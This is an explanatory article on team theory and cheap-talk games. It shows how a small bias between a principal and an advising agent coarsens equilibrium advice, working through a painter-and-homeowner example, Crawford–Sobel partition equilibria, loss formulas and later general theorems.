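# How team-optimal behavior degrades when principal and agent payoffs differ slightly

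## Teams, principals and agents, and what a small difference means

In economics and decision theory, a team is a group of decision-makers who share one payoff function but hold different information and control different actions. The team optimum is the highest expected payoff the group can reach. Few real groups fit this definition exactly. A department head cares a little more about her own department than the firm does, and a financial adviser may like slightly more risk than his client. So economists, and later control engineers, have asked how much of the team optimum a group can still achieve when its members' payoffs differ slightly.

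A small difference between the principal's and agent's payoffs often does only a small amount of harm. In some games, however, the harm stays the same size even as the difference shrinks toward zero. Telling the two kinds of game apart requires some definitions.

### What a team is

The term "team" comes from the economist Jacob Marschak, whose *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) proposed the team as "a particularly simple form of organization" with which to begin a science of organizations. Roy Radner supplied much of the mathematics in 1962, and they published the standard book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, in 1972. According to *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008), they started from three differences among the members of an organization: the actions they control, what they know, and their goals. Marschak and Radner kept the first two and assumed a common goal.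 In present-day terms, a team is a common-payoff game, in which every player has the same payoff function.

Assuming a common goal means setting incentives aside. Groves and Radner (1972) acknowledged this in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, which studies how a resource manager should divide a scarce input among several enterprises. They pictured each manager as a computer that an engineer programs for the good of the whole system, so no manager needs an incentive to report accurately.

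Human members of a team don't need one either. Suppose one member learns something and passes it on. Her colleague can still act as he would have without the message, so the best plan with the message is at least as good as the best plan without it. Everyone has the same payoff, so a better plan for the group is also better for her. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021) conclude in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions* that, unless messages are costly or the channel is limited, a team member can always reveal more without any loss of performance. This argument no longer holds once goals differ, because the colleague may use the new information for ends the informer doesn't share.

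Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied this problem in a firm. The head of the firm is the principal, whose payoff is the standard for judging outcomes. The subunit managers are agents, who inform the head and act for him. Each manager reports on local conditions, and the head uses the reports to make a decision that affects every subunit's profit. A manager who cares only about her own subunit may therefore expect more profit from a false report than from the true one.

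Groves also described the familiar remedy of paying every employee a fixed salary plus a positive share of the organization's total payoff. The team's best plan then becomes each employee's best plan too, even if the share is only one percent. So payoffs don't have to be identical for team behavior, since a positive multiple of the principal's payoff plus a constant works equally well.

### The painter and the homeowner

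Most of what theorists know about slightly different interests concerns advice. Suppose a homeowner is about to order paint. Only the painter has inspected the walls, so only he knows how much the house needs. This amount is the state, s, measured as a fraction of a drum from 0 to 1. The homeowner initially considers every amount in that range equally likely. The painter names a figure, and she then orders an amount a, the action. She wants a to equal s, and her payoff is −(a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The painter wants some extra in case he runs short. His payoff is −(a − s − b)², which is highest when she orders b more than the house needs.

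This is a sender-receiver game of the kind that *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) made standard. The painter is the sender and agent, and the homeowner is the receiver and principal. His statement is cheap talk. It doesn't directly reduce his payoff or bind anyone, and she can't verify it before ordering.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the conditions for games of this type. In every state, the agent sends a message that is best for him given how the principal will respond. The principal takes the action that is best for her given what she believes after hearing the message. Her beliefs must follow from the agent's actual strategy by the rules of probability, so he cannot systematically fool her. If the painter always added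 a tenth of a drum, she would know it and subtract a tenth.

Under full revelation, the principal learns the state exactly. The homeowner then orders the right amount every time and loses nothing, which is the team optimum. Babbling is the opposite extreme, an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the principal ignores them. The painter says "plenty" whatever he has seen, and she orders half a drum regardless. Her expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, the variance of a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) points out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. The painter gains nothing by being informative if she ignores him, and she has no reason to listen if his messages are uninformative.

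Even at b = 0, when a painter and a homeowner have identical interests, they can babble, and neither can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone.

Full revelation is more fragile. It requires that in every state the agent weakly prefer the principal's ideal action for that state to her ideal action for any other state. This always holds when b = 0. But if b = 0.05 and a house needs 0.40, a painter who reports 0.40 gets an order of 0.40, while he prefers 0.45 and can get it by reporting 0.45. He can gain by overstating the need by b for any positive b, however small, so exact full revelation is no longer an equilibrium. There can still be a partition equilibrium, in which the agent reveals only which interval contains the state.

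### Two measures of closeness

The bias, b, is the distance between the action the agent wants and the action the principal wants in the same state. The payoff gap, epsilon (ε), is the largest difference between the two payoff functions over all states and actions. Papers on advice mostly use b, while general theorems about games tend to use ε.

For the painter and the homeowner the conversion is simple algebra. Subtract her payoff from his:

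−(a − s − b)² + (a − s)² = 2b(a − s) − b².

Both a and s lie between 0 and 1, so a − s lies between −1 and 1. The difference is largest in absolute value at a − s = −1, where it equals −(2b + b²), so ε = 2b + b². A bias of 0.05 gives a payoff gap of 0.1025, and a bias of 0.01 gives 0.0201.

The payoffs differ most when the house needs a full drum and the homeowner orders nothing, which no one expects to happen. If she orders the right amount, they differ by only b², or 0.0025 when b is 0.05. So ε can greatly overstate how much the payoffs differ in sensible play.

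The payoff gap can also understate the disagreement over actions. If an agent's payoff is within ε of the homeowner's, whatever its shape, his favorite action lowers her payoff by at most 2ε, because switching from her payoff to his and back introduces an error of at most ε each way. Her loss is the square of the distance between their preferred actions, so his can lie as far as √(2ε) from hers. A payoff gap of 0.02 thus permits a disagreement of 0.2, or a fifth of a drum. Her payoff is nearly flat around its peak, so a small change in payoff can move the preferred action a long way.

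The payoff difference ε means little until the two payoffs are on a common scale. An employee who receives one percent of the profit has a payoff very far from the firm's, yet she behaves as a team member. The bias b avoids this scaling problem, but it depends only on where the two payoffs peak. A painter who wants exactly the right amount of paint but minds a shortage more than a surplus has b = 0, yet he would still disagree with the homeowner about how much to order under uncertainty. Neither measure accounts for differences in beliefs. Kazıklı and colleagues note that two parties with the same cost function but different prior probabilities are also misaligned. Marschak and Radner's team avoids this problem because its members start from common beliefs.

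### Three questions in one

The question of whether nearly aligned parties reach a "near-team outcome" can mean three things: whether at least one equilibrium lies close to the team optimum, whether every equilibrium does, or whether two particular people will actually end up close to it on a given occasion. The answers can differ, and much confusion comes from proving one claim and asserting another.

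When b = 0, the painter and homeowner have an equilibrium that attains the team optimum, in which he tells the truth and she believes him. They also have a babbling equilibrium that doesn't attain it, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they will play. Since babbling can occur without any bias, we can't attribute the whole 1/12 loss to bias when babbling occurs in a game with a small bias.

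Team theorists met the same issue early. Radner called a plan "person-by-person maximal" if no single member could improve it, which game theorists now call an equilibrium, and distinguished it from the team optimum, the plan that is best overall. If two friends want to meet and both go to the worse of two cafés, their plan is person-by-person maximal. *What Is Team Theory?* describes the field's main problem as finding the conditions under which such a plan is also the team optimum. According to Ui, Radner showed that if the common payoff is a smooth, concave function of everyone's actions in every state (one hill, with no separate lower summits), then, given some technical conditions, a plan that no member can improve by a small change is the team optimum. The theorem doesn't rule out babbling in a game of advice, because it takes each member's information as given, whereas what the principal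 knows in such a game depends on what the agent chooses to say.

An agent who deviates from the team optimum can gain at most 2ε, by the same back-and-forth argument as before. In the paint example, the honest painter's best lie gains him only b². In equilibrium analysis, even a gain of 0.0025 is reason enough to lie. Groves observed in a footnote that most economic theory assumes producers will act to gain an extra penny. Real people may not bother, so play could stay closer to the team optimum than any equilibrium does. They may also fail to coordinate and do worse.

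### What continuity gives, and what it doesn't

A general result called the closed-graph property seems to imply that small payoff differences are harmless. It applies to a sequence of games with continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets (closed and bounded ones, in the simplest cases), where the payoffs converge to those of a limit game. If we choose an equilibrium of each game and those equilibria converge to some pair of strategies, that pair is an equilibrium of the limit game.

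To prove this by contradiction, suppose the limiting pair is not an equilibrium. Then some player could gain some amount d > 0 by deviating in the limit game. Far along the sequence, payoffs and strategies are almost the same as in the limit, so the player would gain at least d/2 from the same deviation there. But those strategies are equilibria, so no player can gain by deviating. With infinitely many states, convergence has to be defined carefully, but the argument holds whenever expected payoffs vary continuously with the strategies.

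As the difference between the principal's and agent's payoffs shrinks to zero, the game approaches a team game, and any limit point of its equilibria is an equilibrium of the team game. If every equilibrium of the team game is optimal, as under Radner's concavity condition with fixed information, then every equilibrium of a sufficiently close game is nearly optimal.

Knowing that limits of equilibria are equilibria usually isn't enough to show that behavior stays close to the team optimum when payoffs differ slightly. If the team game also has a bad equilibrium, the equilibria of nearby games may all be close to that one. Some equilibria of the team game may not be limits of nearby games' equilibria, so a good equilibrium may have none of them close to it.

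A small game without private information shows how badly team-optimal behavior can degrade. Principal and agent each pick 1, 2 or 3 at the same time, with 1 counted as one above 3. They succeed if they pick the same number or if the principal's number is one above the agent's. Success is worth 1 to both, except that the principal slightly prefers to be one above and the agent slightly prefers to match. The table gives the principal's payoff first, and ε is a small positive number.

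| | Agent picks 1 | Agent picks 2 | Agent picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal picks 1 | 1 − ε, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 − ε |
| Principal picks 2 | 1, 1 − ε | 1 − ε, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Principal picks 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 − ε | 1 − ε, 1 |

When ε = 0, the principal and agent are a team, and each of the six successful pairs is an equilibrium worth 1. When ε is positive but below 1, none of the six is an equilibrium. If the numbers match, the principal gains by moving up one. If she is one above, the agent gains by moving up to match her, and so on round the circle. In the only equilibrium, each picks a number at random with equal probability, and they succeed two-thirds of the time. The principal then expects (2 − ε)/3, compared with the team optimum of 1, so she loses about a third however small ε is.

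The closed-graph property holds here without exception: picking at random is an equilibrium of the team game too, just a poor one. In this game even the weakest of the three questions, whether some equilibrium lies near the team optimum, has the answer no. (Two actual people would probably settle on a number and forgo the billionth, which is why the question about play needs its own evidence.)

The good equilibria vanish because at each of them one player has another choice that is exactly as good, and even a slight preference for it would make that player switch. Wolitzky raises a related worry about some well-known models of advice in which the agent's preferences don't depend on the state. There the agent is indifferent among his messages and happens to choose among them in a way that reveals information about the state. If he had even a slight preference of his own over the principal's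 actions, it seems his messages would follow that preference instead of the state. Wolitzky leaves this as an open research problem.

A small enough payoff difference has no effect when there are no ties. If every deviation from the team plan lowers the deviator's payoff in the team game by at least d, a payoff gap below d/2 cannot make any deviation attractive. Wolitzky's finite example illustrates this in a game of advice. Suppose houses need only 0, ¼, ½ or ¾ of a drum of paint. If a painter has a bias of 3/16 and a house needs no paint, he will claim it needs ¼, because that gets him within 1/16 of the amount he wants, while the truth would leave him 3/16 short. With a bias of 1/8 or less, claiming ¼ would overshoot the amount he wants by at least as much as the truth would fall short, so full revelation still holds.

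The largest harmless bias is half the step between neighboring states. If needs come in hundredths of a drum, that is 0.005 of a drum, and if any amount is possible, it is zero. A small enough bias therefore does no damage when the list of states is fixed, but any given bias prevents full revelation if the states are close enough together. The accuracy of a partition equilibrium then depends on how many intervals the bias allows.

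## How a small bias makes advice coarse

When the possible states are evenly spaced, a bias of up to half a step does no harm, because even the smallest lie would overshoot the agent's preferred action by at least as much as the truth falls short of it. With a larger bias, the advice loses detail about the higher states first. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) describes a game with five states, numbered 1 to 5, in which the principal wants her action to equal the state and the agent wants it to be b higher. The agent can reveal the state exactly when b = 0 and, by the rule above, when b = ½. With b = 1, he can credibly convey only whether the state is 1. If he indicates that it isn't, the principal chooses 3 or 4. An agent in state 1 wants action 2, so he gains nothing by lying, since the truth gets him 1 and the lie gets him 3 or 4. With b = 2, he wants action 3 in state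 1 and would rather lie, so the only possible advice is babbling, which conveys no information.

### Why precise advice breaks down

If a house can need any amount of paint, the painter can inflate his estimate by as little as he likes, and he would do so whenever the homeowner followed his advice exactly. Agreeing on a code doesn't help. If they both understand that the painter adds b to every figure and the homeowner subtracts it, the painter would do better to add 2b.

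This argument rules out perfect advice, but it leaves open whether something very close to perfect might survive. To see why it can't, take any two orders that both occur in some equilibrium, a low one L and a high one H. The painter prefers whichever is closer to s + b, the amount he wants. He therefore brings about the low order only when s + b is no higher than the midpoint of the two, that is, when s is at most (L + H)/2 − b. The homeowner can work this out too. When she hears the message that leads to L, she knows the house needs at most (L + H)/2 − b, so she orders no more than that. Hence L ≤ (L + H)/2 − b, which rearranges to

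H − L ≥ 2b.

Any two orders that occur in equilibrium must be at least 2b apart. With a bias of 0.01, at most 51 different orders fit between 0 and 1, however many things the painter might say. (The true maximum turns out to be 7.)

By the same comparison, if the painter prefers one order both for a house that needs 0.3 and for a house that needs 0.4, he prefers it for every house in between. The houses that lead to the same order therefore form an interval, and the result is a partition equilibrium.

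His language could still sound precise. He could name a figure to three decimal places, drawn at random from the interval that contains the true figure, and the homeowner would use it only to identify the interval. Sobel points out that messages in this model get their meaning only from how they are used in an equilibrium.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium advice takes this form well beyond the paint example. As Sobel restates the theorem, the payoffs must be smooth and strictly concave in the action, both parties must want a higher action when the state is higher, and the agent's ideal action must always exceed the principal's. The number of intervals then has a maximum, and at least one equilibrium exists for every number from one up to that maximum. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey independently introduced a similar game in an article that circulated in 1981. Crawford and Sobel's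 theorem is correct, but their original proof contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) exposed these with a counterexample and repaired the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

### Each interval is 4b longer than the one below

For the painter and the homeowner, we can calculate the intervals exactly. We number them from the bottom and let ℓᵢ be the length of interval i. When the homeowner learns that the need lies in a certain interval, every amount in it is equally likely, so she orders the midpoint.

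Now consider a house exactly on the border between interval i and interval i + 1. The painter must be indifferent between the two messages there. If he strictly preferred the higher one, he would also prefer it for houses slightly below the border, and they would no longer belong to the lower interval. The lower order is ℓᵢ/2 below the border and the higher order is ℓᵢ₊₁/2 above it, while the amount he wants is b above it. The two orders are equally far from what he wants when

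ℓᵢ/2 + b = ℓᵢ₊₁/2 − b, or ℓᵢ₊₁ = ℓᵢ + 4b.

With a bias of 0.12, for example, the best equilibrium has two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The second is longer by 0.48, or 4b. If the painter says "a little," she orders 0.13, and if he says "a lot," she orders 0.63. Suppose a house needs 0.25, so he would like her to order 0.37. Saying "a little" leaves him 0.24 short, and saying "a lot" gives him 0.26 too much, so he says "a little" and gets about a third of what he wants.

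The large overshoot deters him from exaggerating, just as the gap between states did when there were only a few of them. In a finite list, no house has to sit on a border, so the gaps can absorb a small bias, but when any amount is possible, some house always does. If the two intervals were equally long, a painter at the border would be indifferent without a bias, and any upward bias would make him prefer the higher message. The upper interval has to be longer so that the higher message overshoots by enough to deter him.

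This makes small claims more credible than large ones. A painter who says the house needs very little is speaking against his own interest, so the homeowner can believe him almost completely. Crawford gives a similar example from Wall Street. During the technology-stock bubble, the Merrill Lynch analyst Henry Blodget rated stocks from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell," and from 1999 to 2001 he gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5. An investor who knew this would have learned little from a favorable rating but a great deal from a 5.

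### How many intervals fit

The N intervals have to fill the whole range from 0 to 1. Since each is 4b longer than the one before, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), and setting this equal to 1 gives the length of the first:

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

The first of N intervals must have a positive length, so N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). The maximum number of intervals, N(b), is the largest whole number that meets this condition. Solving the quadratic shows that N(b) equals −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up if it isn't a whole number. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the game as a benchmark for language models and lists maximums of 7, 4, 3 and 2 intervals for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

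When the bias b is 0.01, 1/(2b) is 50. At most seven intervals fit, because 7 × 6 (42) is below 50 but 8 × 7 (56) is above it. With eight intervals, the formula would give the first one a length of −0.015.

Two intervals are possible only if b < ¼. At b = ¼ the first interval has shrunk to nothing, and only babbling remains. With that bias, the painter of a house that needs no paint wants an order of a quarter of a drum. If he admits the truth he gets nothing, and if he says what everyone else says he gets half a drum, which is equally far from what he wants. With a larger bias he strictly prefers the half drum, so he would never send even the most credible message, that the house needs nothing. A bias of a quarter of the range is enough to prevent useful communication, even though both people still want more paint for a house that needs more.

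Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, along with one equilibrium for each number of intervals up to N(b). Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions that the uniform case meets, that before the agent learns the state both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. With a bias of 0.04, the homeowner's expected loss is 0.0833 with one interval, 0.0224 with two, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four. Most of the benefit comes from the first division. The fourth interval covers only the houses that need less than a hundredth of a drum, and it reduces the loss very little. The figures that follow assume that the two parties settle on the best of these equilibria, though they might not.

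### What the principal loses

Within an interval of length ℓ, the homeowner orders the midpoint, and her expected squared error is ℓ²/12. The chance that the house falls in that interval is ℓ. Her loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. To add up the cubes, write each length as the average length, 1/N, plus or minus its deviation from that average. The deviations are evenly spaced and cancel in pairs, and what remains is

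loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the loss, so it is in fractions of a drum.

| Bias b | Intervals N(b) | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Principal's loss | b/3 | Typical error |
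|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.0400 | 0.188 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0133 | 0.115 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.057 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.0035 | 0.0875 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 | 0.018 |

The first row follows from the lengths of the two intervals, 0.26 and 0.74. Their cubes are 0.0176 and 0.4052, and the sum of the cubes divided by 12 is 0.0352. For the third row, the formula gives 1/588 + 0.0001 × 48/3, or 0.0017 + 0.0016.

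These losses are larger than one might expect from such small biases. A painter who wants an extra hundredth of a drum causes a typical error of nearly six hundredths, and one who wants an extra thousandth causes a typical error of eighteen thousandths. As the bias shrinks, the error shrinks more slowly, so it becomes an ever larger multiple of the bias.

The homeowner still does well, though, compared with having no advice. Under babbling her loss is 1/12, or 0.0833, which is therefore the value of perfect information to her. She forgoes about 42 percent of that value with a bias of 0.12, 16 percent with 0.04, about 4 percent with 0.01, and less than half of 1 percent with 0.001. Coarse advice can still be valuable because the first few distinctions remove most of her uncertainty.

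### The seven intervals at a bias of 0.01

The complete equilibrium for a bias of one hundredth shows where the errors occur. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give the same six cut points.

| What the house needs | Length of interval | What she orders | Largest error | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.011 | under 0.1% |
| 0.023 to 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.6% |
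| 0.086 to 0.189 | 0.103 | 0.137 | 0.051 | 2.7% |
| 0.189 to 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.260 | 0.071 | 7.4% |
| 0.331 to 0.514 | 0.183 | 0.423 | 0.091 | 15.4% |
| 0.514 to 0.737 | 0.223 | 0.626 | 0.111 | 27.9% |
| 0.737 to 1 | 0.263 | 0.869 | 0.131 | 45.9% |

A house that needs almost no paint gets almost exactly the right amount. If a house needs three-quarters of a drum, the homeowner orders about 0.87, an error twelve times the bias. Just over a quarter of houses fall in the top interval, and they account for nearly half the expected loss. The painter's bias is 0.01 for every house, but his advice is far less reliable on large jobs than a test on small ones would suggest.

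### Why the loss approaches b/3

If N is the maximum number of intervals, 1/(2b) lies between N(N − 1) and N(N + 1). When b is small, N is large and both limits are close to N², so N² is approximately 1/(2b). Substituting this into the loss formula makes each of its two terms about b/6, for a total loss of about b/3.

In fact, b/3 is already a good estimate at quite large biases. For a given N, the loss formula is a quadratic in b that equals b/3 exactly at both ends of the range of biases for which N is the maximum. The curve bends upward, so between those ends it lies below the straight line b/3. It can't lie far below. Treated as a function of N, the formula never falls under (b − b²)/3. For every bias up to ¼, then, the loss in the best equilibrium satisfies

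(b − b²)/3 ≤ loss ≤ b/3.

As the bias falls, each new interval starts at zero length and grows, so the principal's loss also shrinks smoothly, even though the number of intervals rises in whole steps. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's general result that the principal gains as preferences become more similar, provided the parties coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals.

Her loss from coarse advice is first-order, meaning that it shrinks in proportion to b. If the painter placed the order himself, he would always order b too much, and she would lose only b², a second-order loss. At a bias of 0.01 that is 0.0001, about one thirty-third of her loss from coarse advice. Most of the damage therefore comes from the information that goes missing because she knows he wants extra, rather than from the extra hundredth itself.

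The same loss looks less dramatic when compared with the payoff gap ε, the largest difference between the two people's payoffs. In this game ε is 2b + b², so for small biases a loss of b/3 is about one-sixth of ε. The homeowner's mistakes are disproportionately large, however, compared with the distance between the two people's preferred orders.

Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, offers another way to see the limit, which also shows how precision varies with the state. From one interval to the next, the length rises from ℓ to ℓ + 4b, so the squared length rises by approximately 8bℓ. Moving up by one interval means moving up by about ℓ. The squared length therefore grows at a rate of about 8b for each unit of s, and since it starts close to zero, an interval around the state s has a length of approximately

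√(8bs).

At a bias of 0.01 this predicts a length of 0.264 around s = 0.87, where the actual length is 0.263. Averaging the squared length, 8bs, over all states and dividing by 12 gives b/3 again. Dilmé develops the method for biases that vary with the state and for states that aren't equally likely.

So interval lengths shrink like the square root of the bias. Halving them requires cutting the bias to a quarter of its size. In the table, reducing the bias from 0.04 to 0.01 halves the typical error, from 0.115 to 0.057. An organization that tries to improve advice by bringing an adviser's interests closer to its own must therefore cut the bias by a larger proportion than it wants to cut the error.

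The first-order rate depends on squared errors. Suppose instead that each person's loss is the distance between the order and the amount he or she wants. The homeowner still orders the midpoint, and the painter at a border still compares the same two distances, so the same intervals form an equilibrium. But the homeowner's expected loss is about 0.47√b. At a bias of 0.01, that is 0.047, almost five times the bias. Squaring makes small errors count for very little, which brings the loss down to b/3.

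The principal's uncertainty matters as much as the bias. If the house may need anything from 0 to R liters of paint, b/R replaces b in the count of intervals, and the loss in squared liters is about bR/3. A painter who wants one extra liter causes a typical error of nearly 6 liters if the need could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and about 4 liters if the homeowner already knows it to within a range of 50. If she can narrow the range to 4 liters on her own, he can't credibly tell her anything more. Whether a bias is "small" therefore depends on how it compares with her uncertainty, and an adviser who is very useful to a client who knows little can be useless to one who is well informed.

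### Who pays for the bias

The painter's bias hurts him as well as the homeowner. In equilibrium she orders the midpoint of the correct interval, so her orders equal the needs on average, and he gets the extra he wants only by accident. His expected loss is the average of (a − s − b)², which equals her loss plus b² because a − s averages zero.

At a bias of 0.01, the principal loses 0.0033 and the agent loses 0.0034. If he revealed the state and she acted on it, she would lose nothing and he would lose only b², or 0.0001. Coarse advice therefore adds the same loss for both at any given bias. Crawford observes that the vagueness is a by-product of the agent's incentive to lie and arises even though the principal anticipates and sees through any lie.

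Both would therefore prefer the truth if the agent could commit to telling it before seeing the state. Even after inspecting the walls, the painter would usually still prefer that she knew the truth. The equilibrium order serves him better than the correct one only if it exceeds the need by less than 2b, which happens for about 13 percent of houses at a bias of 0.01.

But she would have to believe his reports, and if she did, he could gain 0.0001 per house by adding a hundredth of a drum to almost every report. Because he cannot promise not to do this, he and she each lose 0.0033.

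## General theorems on advice between parties with close interests

The estimate that the principal loses b/3 assumes that every state is equally likely, that the loss from an error is the error squared, and that the painter wants the same extra amount for every house. Crawford and Sobel's model is much more general, and they proved, under some further conditions, that the principal gains as the two parties' preferences become more similar. Their result left open whether advice becomes nearly perfect as the disagreement disappears, because a loss can keep falling without approaching zero.

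### Nearly perfect advice in the general model

Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, showed that communication approaches full revelation as the two parties' preferences converge, provided they play the most informative equilibrium. Agastya, Chakraborty and Bag (2015), in *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game*, established the same result for Crawford and Sobel's general model and presented it as completing Crawford and Sobel's analysis. That model assumes smooth, concave payoffs and ideal actions that rise with the state, but it does not require quadratic losses or uniformly distributed states.

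The homeowner can therefore pick any tolerance, such as a typical error of a hundredth of a drum, and some equilibrium will meet it once the painter's preferences are close enough to hers. This answers the weakest of the three questions about near-team outcomes, whether at least one equilibrium lies close to the team optimum. But the equilibria with only a few intervals remain, and they improve little as the bias falls. With five intervals and evenly spread states, the homeowner loses at least 1/300 even if the painter's bias is a millionth of a drum, because she can't distinguish more than five kinds of house.

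A rough argument shows why smooth payoffs are enough. We build an equilibrium from the bottom of the range upward. Once we fix the length ℓ of one interval, the painter's indifference at its upper border determines the length of the next. If the biggest disagreement over actions in any state is B, the bias changes the length by at most 4B at each border. Uneven probabilities and lopsided payoffs also change the length, but by at most Cℓ² for some constant C, because smooth functions are nearly flat or nearly symmetric within a short interval.

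Each interval covers a distance ℓ, so the squared length grows by at most about 8B + 2Cℓ² per unit of distance. If the first interval is about √B long, the squared length stays below a fixed multiple of B up to the top of the range, so all the intervals shrink to zero as B does. A small adjustment to the first length makes the last interval end exactly at 1. Dilmé constructs equilibria in the same way. The argument fails for payoffs with a sharp kink at the peak, and *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) shows that a tiny bias can then keep advice coarse.

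### How coarse the advice is in each state

The homeowner can't tell from convergence alone how close is close enough. Dilmé worked out the rate of convergence and how the precision of advice varies from one state to another. In his main model, each party's loss is still the squared error, but the agent's bias can depend on the state. The bias equals β·b(s), where the number β (beta) gives its size and the function b(s) gives its shape. If b(s) = 1 in every state, β is the constant bias of the paint example. Where b(s) is negative, the agent wants a lower action than the principal does. The states have a probability density f(s), which is positive everywhere and has no jumps or kinks.

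The coarseness of communication at a state, c(s), is the squared length of the interval that contains s, divided by β, in the limit as β becomes small. Since squared lengths shrink in proportion to β, dividing by β leaves a quantity that depends only on the shape of the bias and the distribution of states. Dilmé proved that in every efficient equilibrium (one that no other equilibrium improves on for one party without hurting the other) coarseness follows the differential equation

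c′(s) = 8b(s) − (2/3) · (f′(s)/f(s)) · c(s).

The first term corresponds to the growth in the painter example, where intervals lengthen by 4b at each border. Here the growth is 4βb(s), so the intervals get shorter where b(s) is negative.

The second term comes from the homeowner's response. Suppose larger needs are more common than smaller ones. When she learns that a house falls in some interval, she orders slightly more than the midpoint, because the upper part of the interval is more likely. For a short interval of length ℓ, the shift is (f′/f)·ℓ²/12. Since ℓ² is proportional to β, this shift is of the same order as the painter's bias. It is also in the direction he wants, so he has less reason to exaggerate. Dilmé calls this shift the receiver's endogenous bias, and only the difference between the painter's bias and hers makes advice coarser from one state to the next.

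Many curves satisfy the equation, one for each starting value of c(0). Coarseness can't be negative, and both parties do better when it is lower, so the efficient equilibria correspond to the lowest curve that never falls below zero. That curve touches zero at some state s*, usually just one, which Dilmé names the communicable state. The agent can convey s* and its immediate surroundings almost exactly, and coarseness builds up from there:

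c(s) = [8 × the integral of b(t)·f(t)^(2/3) from s* to s] / f(s)^(2/3).

When all states are equally likely, this is eight times the area under b between s* and s, counted as negative when s is below s*.

The principal's loss follows easily. Inside an interval of length ℓ her expected squared error is about ℓ²/12, which equals β·c(s)/12. Averaging over the states gives

loss ≈ β × the average of c(s)/12.

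The agent's loss is the same to this accuracy, since his bias adds only terms much smaller than β. With a constant bias and uniformly distributed states, the communicable state is 0, c(s) = 8s, and the average of 8s/12 is 1/3, so the loss is β/3, as before.

The distribution of states can make advice finer or coarser. Suppose the painter's bias is constant but large jobs are common, with a density that rises linearly from almost zero at s = 0 to 2 at s = 1. Compared with the case where jobs are evenly spread, coarseness falls from 8s to 4.8s, and the average loss falls from β/3 to 0.27β. If small jobs are common instead, and the density falls linearly to almost zero, advice is coarser for every house than in the evenly spread case. The average loss is still β/3, because the houses that get the worst advice are rare.

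Dilmé extends the same method beyond squared errors to payoffs that have three derivatives and curve downward at their peak, and the loss remains proportional to β. If errors hurt the principal more in higher states, she shifts her action upward within each interval, just as she does when higher states are more likely. If one party minds overshooting more than undershooting, that asymmetry also enters the equation, but only in proportion to c(s). A smooth asymmetry therefore changes the constant in front of β but not the rate.

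### Bias that points inward or outward

A painter who always wants extra is biased in one direction, but for other agents the direction of the bias may depend on the state. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, calls a bias outward if the agent wants a higher action than the principal in the highest state and a lower one in the lowest state. Such an agent tends to exaggerate in both directions. An agent with an inward bias wants a lower action than the principal in the highest state and a higher one in the lowest, so he tends to play down extreme states.

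The direction of the bias affects how many distinct messages an agent can credibly send. A bias that is upward in every state caps the number of intervals, but Gordon reports from his earlier work that an outward bias allows equilibria with any number of intervals. With an outward bias, the two parties agree exactly at some state in the middle, and near that state the agent has almost no motive to mislead, so the intervals there can be arbitrarily short. The agent still doesn't reveal the state fully, because the extra intervals cluster around the agreement state, while those near the extremes keep a length of about √(β·c(s)).

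If the agent's bias is outward around a single agreement state, that state is the communicable one. If the bias is inward, the communicable state lies at one end of the range instead, so the most precise advice concerns an extreme, where the parties may disagree the most. Suppose states are equally likely and the agent's inward bias shrinks steadily to zero at s = ½. Advice is then coarsest at s = ½, where the agent and the principal want the same thing. If a painter could report a medium-sized house precisely, painters with small or large houses would also claim to have one.

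### When closer interests make advice worse

A smaller bias always means better advice if the agent's bias is constant, but reducing disagreement does not always improve advice from an agent whose bias points inward.

For example, a painter might prefer moderate orders. He wants β more paint than a house needs if it needs less than half a drum, and β less if it needs more than half. Then b(s) is +1 for s below ½ and −1 for s above it, with a smooth switch over a narrow band around ½. All needs are equally likely. Coarseness rises from zero at s = 0 to 4 at s = ½, at a rate of 8, and then falls at the same rate to zero at s = 1. Its average is 2, so the loss is 2β/12, or β/6.

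Now suppose the homeowner finds another painter who disagrees with her half as much about large jobs and exactly as much about small ones. Coarseness still rises to 4 at s = ½, but it then falls at a rate of only 4, so it is still 2 when s reaches 1. It averages 2 over the lower half and 3 over the upper half, or 2.5 overall, so the loss is 2.5β/12, or about 0.208β. This is a quarter more than the loss with the first painter, even though the second is at least as close to her in every state.

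These are approximations for small β, but the exact equilibria at β = 0.01 show the same effect. The table gives the best equilibrium for each painter, with the switch at ½ spread over a few hundredths of a drum.

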